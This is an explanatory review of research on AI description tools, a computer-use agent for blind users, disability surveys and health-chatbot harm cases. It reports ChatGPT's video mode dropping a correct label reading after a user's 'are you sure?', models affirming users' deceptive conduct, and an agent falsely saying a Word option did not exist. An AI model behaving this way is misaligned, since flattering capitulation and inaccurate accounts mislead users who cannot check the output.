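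The assistive tool worked well when the object was still and clearly in view. One participant held up three chocolate bars, asked which had the most cocoa and got the right answer. Another got useful advice to tilt a bar away from the light to reduce glare.

ChatGPT gave information only when someone asked for it, even after agreeing to give it unprompted. One man turned a spice bottle all the way round, waiting for ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the label, and heard nothing. A woman looking for an umbrella asked 18 times whether it was visible before she found it.

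ChatGPT sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of the picture. It told a participant who asked about the calories in cartons of juice that 150 to 170 was typical, although the cartons in the test contained 35 or 100. Most of its directions were wrong or unclear. OpenAI warned users not to rely on the video mode for live navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

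The most worrying failure involved two identical spray bottles. ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of one as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT wrongly changed its answer to peppermint citrus and insisted that the label said so. Asking "are you sure?" is a natural way to check an answer.

Some participants benefited even from imperfect descriptions by combining them with their own skills. A woman with a little sight in one eye could not make out a building's glass doors. ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance while listening for people coming in.

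Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with a sighted volunteer on the phone. The volunteer could speak up as soon as something relevant came into view. The agent received the same kind of video but could not start speaking in response to it. Two short recordings of one person can't show how often this difference matters, but it helps explain why someone might have to ask about an umbrella 18 times. Google's Guided Vision mode seems to address part of this weakness, but none of these studies tested it.

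### Agents that operate the computer

A computer-use agent carries out an instruction by clicking and typing in ordinary programs, whereas an image-description tool leaves the user to act on its answer. Such agents could be very useful to blind people, because screen readers present a program's controls one at a time and many programs assume that the user can see the layout.

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an AI agent to use on their own computers for three weeks. After each command, the software sent GPT-5 a screenshot and a list of the controls on the screen, then carried out the action the model chose and gave a spoken update. It repeated these steps until the model signalled that the task was done.

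The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, such as Word, Excel and Zoom. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them, partly completed 34.3% and failed at 13.2%. On the partly completed tasks, it carried out an average of 68% of the necessary steps.

For a blind user, a partly completed task may be worse than an outright failure. In one case, the agent inserted a page number but aligned it to the right instead of the centre. In another, it selected the PDF option when saving a document but never pressed the final Save button, so the user might have discovered only later that there was no file. It also kept adding extra worksheets because it did not detect that it had finished. A sighted person would notice most of these mistakes at a glance.

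The agent did best with simple commands for visible controls, such as changing a font. It often failed when the right option was inside another menu. For example, it could set narrow margins in Word, but when a participant asked for custom margins, it wrongly reported that Word had no such option. It also sometimes used one program's procedures in another, such as Word's in OneNote, where it completed only 35% of commands, compared with 53% in Word.

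Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands on four other models, which completed 38% to 48.5% of them. The best of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not significantly worse than GPT-5. The failures were therefore not limited to one company's model, though newer models would probably complete more of the commands.

The 52.5% covers only what participants chose to try. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying tasks similar to those that had failed. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to give at least ten commands a day, so some commands may have been experiments rather than things people needed done. The study did not measure how long the same tasks would have taken with a screen reader alone, so it can't show whether the agent saved anyone time. It may well not have saved time for experts who already knew the keyboard shortcuts.

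Participants wanted help when they were stuck, such as an explanation of an unfamiliar menu or of what had just changed, but not necessarily an agent that did everything for them. They also wanted control over steps that are hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Asking first would give the user a chance to stop a wrong action, but only if the agent accurately describes what it is about to do.

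### How users check answers, and what it costs

Blind users know that these tools make mistakes. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 of them in 2023, when most still used older apps for reading text and recognising objects. Many had learned an app's weaknesses by trying it on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar did not sell.

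Touch and sound are often the quickest ways to check what an object is. When an app described a package as possibly ice pops, one participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another shakes tins to tell beans from tomatoes. But people can't check the dose printed on a pill bottle by feeling the bottle.

People also catch many errors through common sense. A web address ending in "dot corn" is obviously "dot com", and a participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues knew that her salad could not have expired as long ago as the app reported. Plausible errors are harder to catch. Alharbi and colleagues describe a case in which an app read the date on a work form as October 1 instead of January 10. Anyone who believed it would have missed the deadline by months.

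Some people check an answer by asking again with new photographs. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) takes three or four from different angles and said, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." If each answer had a 22% chance of being false, independently of the others, three answers would all be false only about 1% of the time, so agreement would be strong evidence. But all three would be true only 47% of the time, so the user would often have to take more photographs. The errors also may not be independent, since one model in the chair-counting tests was wrong every time for some scenes.

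A second app can help reveal errors if it makes different mistakes. In the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, one participant photographed a room with two apps. One described a clock and the other a hat, so the participant knew something was wrong but not which app to believe. Agreement between apps is weaker evidence than it used to be, since several now run on similar models and may make the same mistakes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) explores a more convenient version of this check, in which users see how several AI descriptions of the same picture differ.

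The best checks use a different source of information. One participant in the 2026 interviews scans a tin's barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches. This works only if the user can find the barcode and the product is in the database. Another blind person told Alharbi and colleagues that it took about six minutes to find the barcode on an imported drink, which the app then failed to recognise. Users can verify a phone number by calling it. One participant called an office extension that Be My AI had read out and reached the school counsellor's line instead.

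When the answer matters, many people ask someone who can see. One participant in the 2026 interviews calls a human volunteer if the AI behaves oddly with money or a document. Asking a person is often the most reliable check, but it can mean showing someone a bank letter or a prescription. People who call only when an answer seems odd will also miss plausible errors.

A check that catches every error is worth making if the trouble it takes is less than the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do. If the error rate is anywhere near the 35% that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found for text, calling a volunteer to check a pill bottle is worthwhile for almost anyone.

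Checking takes effort even when the user can see every mistake. For most of the study Harrell could correct the text on screen, yet he left errors in about a third of his sentences. In conversation, he may often have preferred to keep talking. A blind person needs effort just to find out whether there is an error, and will probably let even more of them pass. Volunteers and sighted friends therefore still help make these tools safe to use, and an employer or public service that replaced these people with an app would also remove the best check on the app.

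## What users report, and individual cases of benefit and harm

Diary studies follow a few people closely. Surveys can reach many more, but they record only the errors that people noticed, remembered and chose to report. Individual cases can be very detailed, but they are even weaker evidence of how often something happens.

### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 of whom had a disability or a health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, March 2026) reported the general results. Hanuschock and Silverman reported the results for descriptions, captions and communication devices in August.

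| Users | Number | Use it at least daily | Hurt by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, blind or low vision | 290 | 51% | 61 (21%) |
| Descriptions, sighted | 332 | 9% | 29 (9%) |
| Captions, deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 54% | 13 (24%) |
| Captions, hearing | 788 | 20% | 71 (9%) |

The hearing group combines two quite different rates. Only 4% of nondisabled caption users said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 12% of hearing people with other disabilities. (The August report prints 15% for the second group, but its own counts, 57 of 473, give 12%.)

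The survey asked whether AI had ever made a mistake that hurt people or made their lives harder, so a yes could mean anything from annoyance to danger. One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Some incidents were near misses, such as when an AI tool made errors with one person's tax forms that would have led to serious filing mistakes if the person hadn't checked the information with a human.

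The deaf sample had only 54 people. Even if the foundation had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval around 24% would run from about 15% to 37%.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind and deaf people are hurt more often because they can't check the output themselves and because they use it when more is at stake. Both explanations are plausible, but frequency of use may matter just as much. Someone who asks for a description every day has about 30 times as many chances to be hurt as someone who asks once a month. Blind users were a little over twice as likely as sighted users to report harm, so their risk per description could well be lower. But they probably miss more errors, and some people may have been hurt by a mistake without tracing the harm to the app. These effects can't be separated because the survey didn't count uses or check the app's answers.

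Among description users, 65% rated the descriptions extremely or mostly accurate, and 57% of caption users said the same of captions. Disabled people rated descriptions higher than nondisabled people did, but rated captions lower. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That may be right about descriptions, since most of the disabled people who used them were blind or had low vision. It is less convincing for captions, because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, and the rest could listen to the audio.

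### Who answered the survey

The American Foundation for the Blind's *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage* invited any adult living in the United States to take part through a web link, so the sample was not random. Baguhn (2025), in *Expanding the Evidence Base*, a talk at an AI conference, also invited the audience to take the survey. The foundation offered the survey in plain language, by phone and in American Sign Language to make it accessible. But 40% of respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 84% had a job, so they were far from typical of disabled Americans.

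This could bias the harm figures in either direction. People who had a bad experience and gave up AI altogether were not eligible, which would make harm look rarer, but those with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer an open invitation. The 21% therefore describes the 290 blind and low-vision people who answered, and is only a rough guide to anyone else. The gap between blind and sighted users is probably more reliable than either figure alone, though the two groups may have heard about the survey in different ways.

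### Benefits and risks beyond descriptions and captions

Many participants used general chatbots as assistive tools. A disabled student who had trouble focusing used AI to break assignments into small steps, and valued a tutor that "doesn't get impatient with me". At work, 32% of disabled participants used AI descriptions and 25% used captions. Of all participants who used AI at work, 56% said it made their job easier, but 44% said it made their job harder.

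Some people needed an AI tool to get past an automated system. A blind job applicant had to take a picture-based test and asked ChatGPT to describe the pictures, but its descriptions kept changing. Another had to close their screen reader because the test blocked other programs, and hired a friend to click the buttons. In all, 21 disabled job seekers (15%) had trouble of this kind with an automated test or interview, compared with three nondisabled ones (5%). These numbers are small, but a test that doesn't work with a screen reader clearly shuts out blind applicants.

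About 9% of disabled and 7% of nondisabled participants had used AI for therapy or mental health support. One participant said they felt less judged by a bot. Four raised safety problems, including dieting advice for a person with an eating disorder and support for delusions or suicidal thinking, though some of the four may have been describing a general worry rather than their own experience. Among people who had tried both AI and a human therapist, 43% found AI less helpful and 29% found it more helpful.

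Privacy mattered a great deal to disabled users. Of all description users, 60% would rather have an app read sensitive papers than ask a person, provided the app kept no images. Only 17% of disabled users would still prefer the app if it shared the images with a technology company, compared with 28% of nondisabled users. Blind people's greater need for access therefore does not necessarily make them willing to give up their privacy.

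The survey provides little evidence about AAC because only 27 participants used it. Six of them (22%) said their device's voice did not represent them at all.

### Using a tool without trusting it

Disabled people may use AI daily without approving of it. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled Americans, 17 of whom used generative AI. None of the 20 trusted it unconditionally, and several used it even though they said outright that they didn't trust it.

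These users usually had no good alternative. A deaf student used AI to transcribe her Zoom classes because her school provided no captions, and she thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course. Another participant, whose professor had shouted at them over the tone of an email, now uses ChatGPT to make every message sound professional. Someone with several disabilities found AI easier than a human helper in one respect, because he didn't have to teach it how to behave around him or manage another person's feelings.

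Johnson and colleagues use the term "accessibility tax" for the extra money, time and personal information that such use requires. A blind woman sent ChatGPT a screenshot of a form and asked which items were selected. It told her they were the ones with red check marks, and she had to remind it again that she was blind. Another participant pointed out that checking the output takes energy, which people with a chronic illness may not have when they need an answer quickly.

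These people came from four disability organisations and from participants' own contacts, and they talked in groups, where one person's opinion can influence the next. The study therefore can't show how many disabled people feel this way. It does undermine the common inference from usage figures that people who keep using a tool are satisfied with it. A developer who infers this may be mistaking dependence for satisfaction, because people will keep using a tool that is wrong fairly often if the alternative is no access at all. Continued use is also evidence of real benefit, though, because people who distrust a tool and still put up with its drawbacks are presumably getting something they value.

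### How many people ask chatbots about their health

Surveys of the general public have much better samples. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and weighted the results to match the national population. In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their health, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. Among people under 30, 28% had asked about mental health.

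Wanting a quick answer was a major reason for 65% of users. But 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a doctor or other provider, and 18% said it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave lack of a regular provider or appointment as a major reason. Many people who ask a chatbot about a health problem are therefore not choosing it over a doctor, just as many people in the focus groups weren't choosing it over a human helper.

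KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest increases were among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users. These figures may be too low, since search engines now show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all users find the information helpful. In KFF's first poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. As in the diary studies, satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. Of the people who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor, who might have corrected a wrong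 answer, though many of them probably didn't need to.

People who used AI for health at least monthly were more confident that they could tell true information from false (69%, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never). They may have learned to spot mistakes, or confident people may use AI more. KFF asked people how confident they were but did not test their ability to do this.

### The label that said to chew four tablets

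One participant in the foundation's survey reported that an AI tool misread the directions on a skin medication as "chew 4 tablets". The participant's account is the only record of the error, with no photograph of the tube or copy of the exchange. No company has been held accountable because the survey report doesn't name the app.

The account is still credible, because researchers have repeatedly measured errors of this kind in image-description tools. No one was harmed, since an ointment can't be chewed. The participant called it "an obvious error" and planned to check such instructions with a human in future. Someone who acted on a more plausible mistake might never have reported it.

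### A rare disease and an abnormal blood test

The best-known case of benefit involves an American boy who had been in pain for three years and had seen 17 doctors. In 2023 his mother told the website of the television programme *Today* that she had typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a rare condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon looked at the scan, confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

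This case is stronger than most such stories because a neurosurgeon confirmed ChatGPT's suggestion. How much ChatGPT helped is still unclear, since it had the results of a scan that doctors had already ordered, and another specialist might have made the same diagnosis from that scan a month later. But the boy had gone three years without an answer, so the suggestion probably saved him at least some time.

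Most cases are less clear-cut. In a blog for Johns Hopkins Medicine, a hospital doctor describes a patient who had put a mildly abnormal test result into a chatbot and received a dramatic recommendation. The patient believed the recommendation, although the chatbot lacked the clinical context to interpret the result. But the chatbot had also prompted the patient to look at the results and bring a question to the doctor. The misleading advice did no lasting damage because the doctor was there to correct it.

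### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape from the hospital. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. After reading about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to remove chloride from his diet and had spent three months using sodium bromide that he bought online. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

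Laboratory tests established the poisoning, but the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it is mainly the man's own account. He told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that chloride can be swapped with bromide. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they think the answer was probably about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more credible but doesn't establish what ChatGPT told him.

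Retellings simplified the case. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, writes that the man asked for a substitute for sodium chloride and "received a recommendation for sodium bromide". The doctors' report doesn't support this claim, which describes a much worse error than mentioning bromide in an answer about chemistry.

In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the company also said that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to prompt people to seek professional advice. Only this safety work bears on whether it could happen again, since the terms concern who is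 responsible.

It is also unclear what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He already distilled his own water, followed an extremely restrictive diet and had decided on the experiment himself. With a search engine, he might have found bromide or a page describing it as toxic, whereas a pharmacist would almost certainly have stopped him.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Ruani also mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts instead of directing him to help. Other families have since brought similar suits.

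OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the boy's death, but not that he used it. In a November 2025 court filing, the company denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot that recommends a crisis line 100 times can still give a dangerous reply another time, and that reply may matter more. A court can examine the full conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case could not, so the evidence of what ChatGPT wrote should be much better. It is harder to determine whether the boy would have lived without ChatGPT, and a court can't establish that completely from transcripts.

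Doctors face the same difficulty with psychosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They note that it is unclear how far such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing illness. A person may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are becoming unwell, and the chatbot may then make them worse.

Counting deaths can't resolve this either. If 16% of adults ask AI about their mental health each year, many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on the risk. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare people who used one with similar people who didn't. Ruani cites a study in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses harmful. This is strong evidence that its safeguards could fail, but the rate depends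 on what the researchers chose to ask, and real teenagers mostly ask about other things. Deaths like the boy's have already led to new laws, which doesn't seem unreasonable, since a product can need fixing before anyone knows how often it fails.

### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a benefit or harm can occur. It can also show how it happened, which suggests what to test. After the bromide case, for example, a developer could check whether its chatbot asks what a chemical is for before suggesting a substitute.

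Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how many people use chatbots, which individual cases don't show. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so KFF's 32% corresponds to about 85 million people a year. If ChatGPT and its rivals seriously harmed one in a million of them, there would be 85 victims, enough for extensive news coverage. If they harmed one in a thousand, there would be 85,000 victims, but the coverage might be much the same, because journalists can't follow up that many stories and most victims would never contact a journalist.

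Nor are the cases that become public a fair sample of the rest.

| | Likely to become public | Likely to stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A chatbot names a disease that 17 doctors missed | A blind man reads a letter from his bank without calling anyone |
| Harm | A man is poisoned and his doctors publish a report | A woman takes the wrong dose for a month and blames her illness for how she feels |

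Medical journals publish unusual cases, and lawyers take on serious ones. A parent whose child gets a diagnosis has good reason to tell people, while a parent who spent six months pursuing a chatbot's wrong suggestion may prefer to forget it. Suppose a thousand parents typed in their children's symptoms and the chatbot named the right rare disease for one of them. That family's story would be accurate and moving, but readers would learn nothing from it about needless worry and tests in the other 999 families. Benefits can also go unrecorded. If a chatbot persuaded somebody not to end their life, there would be no lawsuit and probably no record.

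There is no reason to expect the benefits and harms missing from public cases to cancel out, and the balance probably differs between uses. The benefits of label readers are small, frequent and rarely newsworthy, so public cases are likely to make these tools look worse than they are. With medical advice, the harm from a wrong answer often looks just like the illness getting worse, so many harms may never be identified.

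Surveys can't easily measure how often using AI for health leads to serious harm. KFF's first poll included 458 people who had used AI for health. If it had asked them about serious harm and none had reported any, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.7% a year, or more than half a million people. Eichenberger and colleagues suggest that doctors ask patients where they get their health information. If doctors did this routinely and recorded the answers, researchers could compare the outcomes of patients who had asked a chatbot with those of similar patients who hadn't. The comparison would still leave out people who took a chatbot's advice and never saw a doctor.

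## Where the line between assistive or diagnostic use and public chatbot use can be drawn

The balance of benefits and harms probably differs between a tool that reads labels, AI used in a clinic and a public chatbot, so it matters a great deal which of them people group together. Two common arguments depend on grouping them. Some people argue that AI helps disabled people and patients so much that the public should accept the harms of chatbots. Others argue that because chatbots have hurt people, the tools that disabled people and clinicians use are suspect too.

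In 2024 NaNoWriMo, an organisation that ran a yearly novel-writing challenge, used a version of the argument from benefit when it called opposition to AI "classist and ableist" (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). Authors Publish (2024), a magazine for writers, suspected a financial motive, but was more alarmed that many authors responded by attacking requests for leniency about spelling and grammar. NaNoWriMo's defence of AI on behalf of disabled people may therefore have left some disabled writers worse off.

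Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper go further than the argument from harm in their booklet *Disability, Technoethics, and Power* (2026). They try to show that the supposed benefits of generative AI don't benefit anyone, disabled or not, and ask readers whether they are prepared to refuse it. "Anyone" is too strong, given the deaf student who transcribed her classes with AI because her school provided no captions. But they also object that companies develop AI with little input from the communities they claim to serve, which can be true even if some people benefit.

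### Product, users and safeguards

Both arguments usually fail because the benefits and harms come from different products, affect different people or arise under different safeguards. Transpara, the program used in the Swedish breast screening trial, gives mammograms a risk score. It can't give advice about salt substitutes, so the case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT is no reason to distrust it. The cancers Transpara helped find don't excuse whatever ChatGPT told him, either.

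When a blind man has ChatGPT read his post aloud, he gets the benefit, but if the families suing OpenAI are right, the same product has harmed other people. He can accept a risk only for himself, so his benefit is not enough to justify the risk to them, even though they all use the same product.

Safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. Penda's clinical officers could reject GPT-4o's advice, whereas a member of the public using the same model usually gets a written warning at most. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google doesn't display even that warning prominently enough in the AI summaries above its search results.

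Sometimes product, user and safeguards are all the same, as when a disabled person uses ChatGPT both to describe pictures and to talk about depression. Even then, a benefit excuses a harm only if preventing the harm would cost the benefit. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *s* of the total harm *H* but destroys a share *t* of the total benefit *B*. It does more good than harm if:

*sH* > *tB*

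If the benefits come to 100 units and the harms to 40, a safeguard that halves the harm and reduces the benefit by 5% prevents 20 units of harm for a loss of 5. It is worth having even though the benefits were already much larger than the harms. But some safeguards take a lot away from disabled users, as OpenAI's restriction on describing faces did. The benefits to blind people were a good argument against that restriction, though not against other safeguards.

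The argument from harm has some force when the flaw is in the model itself, because apps built on the model can inherit it. Stimpunks, an organisation for neurodivergent and disabled people, cites research in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions nearly 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. That research was about personal conduct, but ChatGPT's video mode seemed to show a similar weakness when it abandoned a correct reading of a spray bottle after a user suggested another scent. Developers of label readers should therefore test for this flaw rather than assume it affects only public chatbots.

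Some harms also occur regardless of who uses the model, such as data centres' use of electricity and water. If access for disabled people made up 2% of a model's use, it would account for roughly 2% of the environmental harm from running it, and its benefits could hardly justify the other 98%.

A better version of the argument from benefit is that companies might never have trained a model good enough for Be My AI without the public's money. If so, a ban on public chatbots could eventually leave blind people without an AI that reads labels to them. But most safeguards, such as better responses to suicidal users, almost certainly cost too little to stop companies from training models.

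### Disability as a defence of AI products

Ashley Shew, a Virginia Tech professor who studies technology and disability, coined the term "technoableism" for an attitude that makes the argument from benefit persuasive. *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures* (Shew, 2024) defines it as a belief that technology is the answer to disability, with disability always cast as a wrong way to be. News stories often reflect this belief, according to *Technoableism and future AI* (Shew, 2021). They present every small development as life-changing and the designers as heroes, and often quote makers and carers but not the people who use the device. Stories about robotic exoskeletons leave out the inaccessible buildings that make the devices seem necessary and the military contractors who want them for soldiers.

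Shew adds in *Symposium Introduction* that people often present disability as a moral reason to invest in technology. When a reporter asked about the greatest worry raised by large language models, Shew named their environmental harm and warned against letting powerful people "cripwash" it by pointing to uses that help disabled people. Shew argues that climate change will hurt disabled people first and most. If that is right, people who defend the technology by citing its benefits to disabled people are overlooking its harm to some of them.

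*Rhetoric vs Responsibility* (Marathe, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses how 11 American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote about disability in 126 blog posts and news articles they published between 2016 and 2025. The companies presented disabled people as beneficiaries, inspirations, testers, co-creators or sources of data (Google, for example, asked for 5,000 more speech samples for Project Euphonia), but almost never as people with authority over a product. The companies borrowed the disability movement's slogan "Nothing About Us Without Us", played down risks with phrases such as "relative accuracy", and promoted accessibility as a way to expand their markets.

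This is good evidence that companies rarely describe disabled people as having power over products, but weaker evidence that they use disability to deflect criticism of chatbots. The sample includes only texts about accessibility, so it can't show how companies respond to other complaints, such as those about teenage users. It also leaves out internal documents, non-profits and specialist makers of assistive technology. A more direct test would be to collect companies' replies to specific criticisms and count how many mention disability. In its reported replies about the bromide case and the boy's suicide, OpenAI cited its terms, its safety work and the user's own conduct, not benefits to disabled people.

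Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?* argues that people use disabled people as "a shield from criticism" in arguments about AI art. It points out that Frida Kahlo and many other disabled artists worked without AI, and quotes a disabled artist who detests it. These examples show that not all disabled artists need AI, but they don't rule out that some benefit from it. In focus groups by Johnson and colleagues, 11 of the 20 disabled participants used generative AI for creative work, including a woman with chronic pain.

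In medicine, the argument from benefit is often a promise that AI will cure cancer. Thomas (2024), in *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine*, describes a talk show on which sceptics and enthusiasts disagreed about AI safety but all accepted this promise. Thomas thinks such claims are often little more than marketing slogans. Software that read MRI scans more accurately would not have helped Ilene Ruhoy, a neurologist with a brain tumour, because her colleagues blamed stress for her symptoms and would not order a scan. By the time she got one, the tumour was 7 cm across, and surgeons could not remove all of it. In a British study that Thomas cites, almost one in three patients with brain tumours saw doctors at least five times before getting the right diagnosis.

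Thomas is right that a more accurate scan reader can't help a patient who never gets a scan. But the same problem may be a reason to value public chatbots, which people can ask when a doctor has dismissed their symptoms as stress. A chatbot might do the same, however, because it learned from records written by such doctors. The promise that AI will help to cure cancer is also a weak defence of chatbots, because the cure would come from particular tools for screening or drug discovery, and their success wouldn't show that a chatbot is safe for a teenager.

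### Replies from disabled users and the industry

Many disabled people who rely on general chatbots object when others speak for them, whether to praise or condemn AI. In *Assistive, not generative*, Gee (2026) complains that universities' discussions of AI begin with cheating, and argues that the resulting stigma harms disabled students who have long relied on AI as assistive technology.

Stimpunks shares Shew's concern about the environment and uses AI anyway. It argues that shaming people for using AI only makes them hide it, which prevents others from helping them use it more safely. It also holds that nobody is in a position to judge whether another person's need is legitimate enough. But it says that AI's benefits don't excuse the companies. It considers the environmental harm of a single text query small, but condemns the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. This position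 seems right because it doesn't use AI's benefits to excuse the companies or its harms to condemn the people who use it.

A general chatbot can also do things that label readers were not built to do. In the focus groups by Johnson and colleagues, a blind designer used ChatGPT to make visual prototypes, which had been an obstacle for years. A man who is losing his sight and hearing had it read Spanish documents to him in Spanish, then used it to translate English ones for his mother. A woman with chronic fatigue and dyslexia said that being helped by people made her "feel more disabled", though she appreciated the help.

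*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response by researchers to the US government, makes a similar case. It lists agency and control for disabled people among the biggest benefits of generative AI. It also quotes a principle that nobody should deploy algorithms that put part of the population at risk. Taken literally, that principle would rule out almost every tool, including the accessibility apps the response promotes, because any app that reads medicine labels will sometimes misread a dose.

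Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, object to treating disabled people as passive recipients of protection. They note that blind people often interpret an AI tool's output in light of what they are doing, such as looking for a particular photo, rather than taking it at face value. This is a good argument against withholding these tools for blind people's own good. But interpreting output this way helps less when an error is plausible and nothing else in the task would reveal it.

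Disabled people don't all agree about generative AI. Three of the 20 people in the focus groups refused to use it, citing its energy and water use, companies' secrecy or the risk to personal information.

Disabled people are also members of the public, and general chatbots can harm them. *The AI Accessibility Divide*, by a disabled writer for Rooted in Rights, describes chatbots that treat disability as a tragedy or an inspiration. The response to the US government cites a study in which ChatGPT usually ranked a CV lower when it included disability-related awards. A blind applicant could therefore use ChatGPT to complete a job application and then lose the job because the employer used ChatGPT to rank CVs.

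Technology companies' trade groups also promote AI as an access tool. The Consumer Technology Association involved disability organisations such as CommunicationFIRST in its white paper, *AI and Accessibility*. *The Transformative Power of AI* (Foster, 2026) promotes AI as a new way for deaf and hard-of-hearing Americans to connect. Its publisher, NetChoice, has challenged technology laws in more than a dozen states. The benefits are still real when a trade group promotes them, and they would be a good argument against a law that restricted captioning, but not against a law about chatbots and children.

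### Type of model and type of product

*The Three Praxes Framework* (2026), a review of accessibility research, concludes that whether assistive technology is good or bad matters less than how people configure it and who oversees it. To decide which evidence applies to which use, people could draw the line by the type of model, the type of product, the user's training, whether the user can check the output, or what alternatives the user has. None of these cleanly separates assistive and diagnostic use from public chatbot use, but the last two are the most useful because they affect how much good or harm an answer does.

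The type of model determines which mistakes are possible. For example, a program that only scores mammograms can't encourage a delusion. But Be My AI, Penda's AI Consult and Google's AMIE all run on general models, so a line based on model type would group them with public chatbots. Narrow models can also fail badly, as Epic's first sepsis model did in Michigan.

A specialised product can be safer than a general one if its maker has added something useful, such as Be My AI's option to call a volunteer. Better feedback also helps. The man who is losing his sight and hearing used to retake photographs with Seeing AI without knowing what was wrong with them. Be My AI then told him that his thumb was covering the camera.

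But a product described as specialised can differ little from a general chatbot. People who can't program can make custom versions of ChatGPT, and the response to the US government warns that nobody has verified the many accessibility apps among them. Studies that compared general models with specialised clinical tools reached opposite conclusions about which were better. The purpose a maker declares matters in law, but it doesn't make the product better at tasks such as reading a dose.

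Specialised makers can also abandon their users. Shew recounts how Second Sight discontinued its retinal implant in 2019, leaving more than 350 blind people with an obsolete device in their eyes and nobody to repair it.

Many people use both assistive products and public chatbots. Of the 17 people in the focus groups who used generative AI, 15 used ChatGPT, including three of the five who used Be My AI. If a wrong answer harms someone who uses both, it may matter little which product gave it.

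### Trained and untrained users

Medical training can help people use a model for diagnosis. In several experiments, doctors and medical students benefited from a model's help, while the public did not. Training offers less protection against a model's convincing mistakes, since Penda's clinical officers often followed the tool's advice when it was harmful.

With assistive tools, it isn't clear who counts as trained. A blind woman who has used image apps for ten years probably knows their weaknesses better than a pharmacist does, but she may not know that a dose is too high. Restricting a tool to people who have completed a course could also exclude the people who need it most. Silverman and colleagues found that, when learning to use AI, more disabled than nondisabled people met barriers such as inaccessible videos and training that required a mouse.

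### Whether the user can check the output

This line seems the best of the five for judging risk, but it doesn't separate assistive use from public use. A man with dysarthria can usually check a message he dictates, as an office worker can, but a blind man asking about a pill bottle usually can't check the answer, much like a patient asking a chatbot about a lump.

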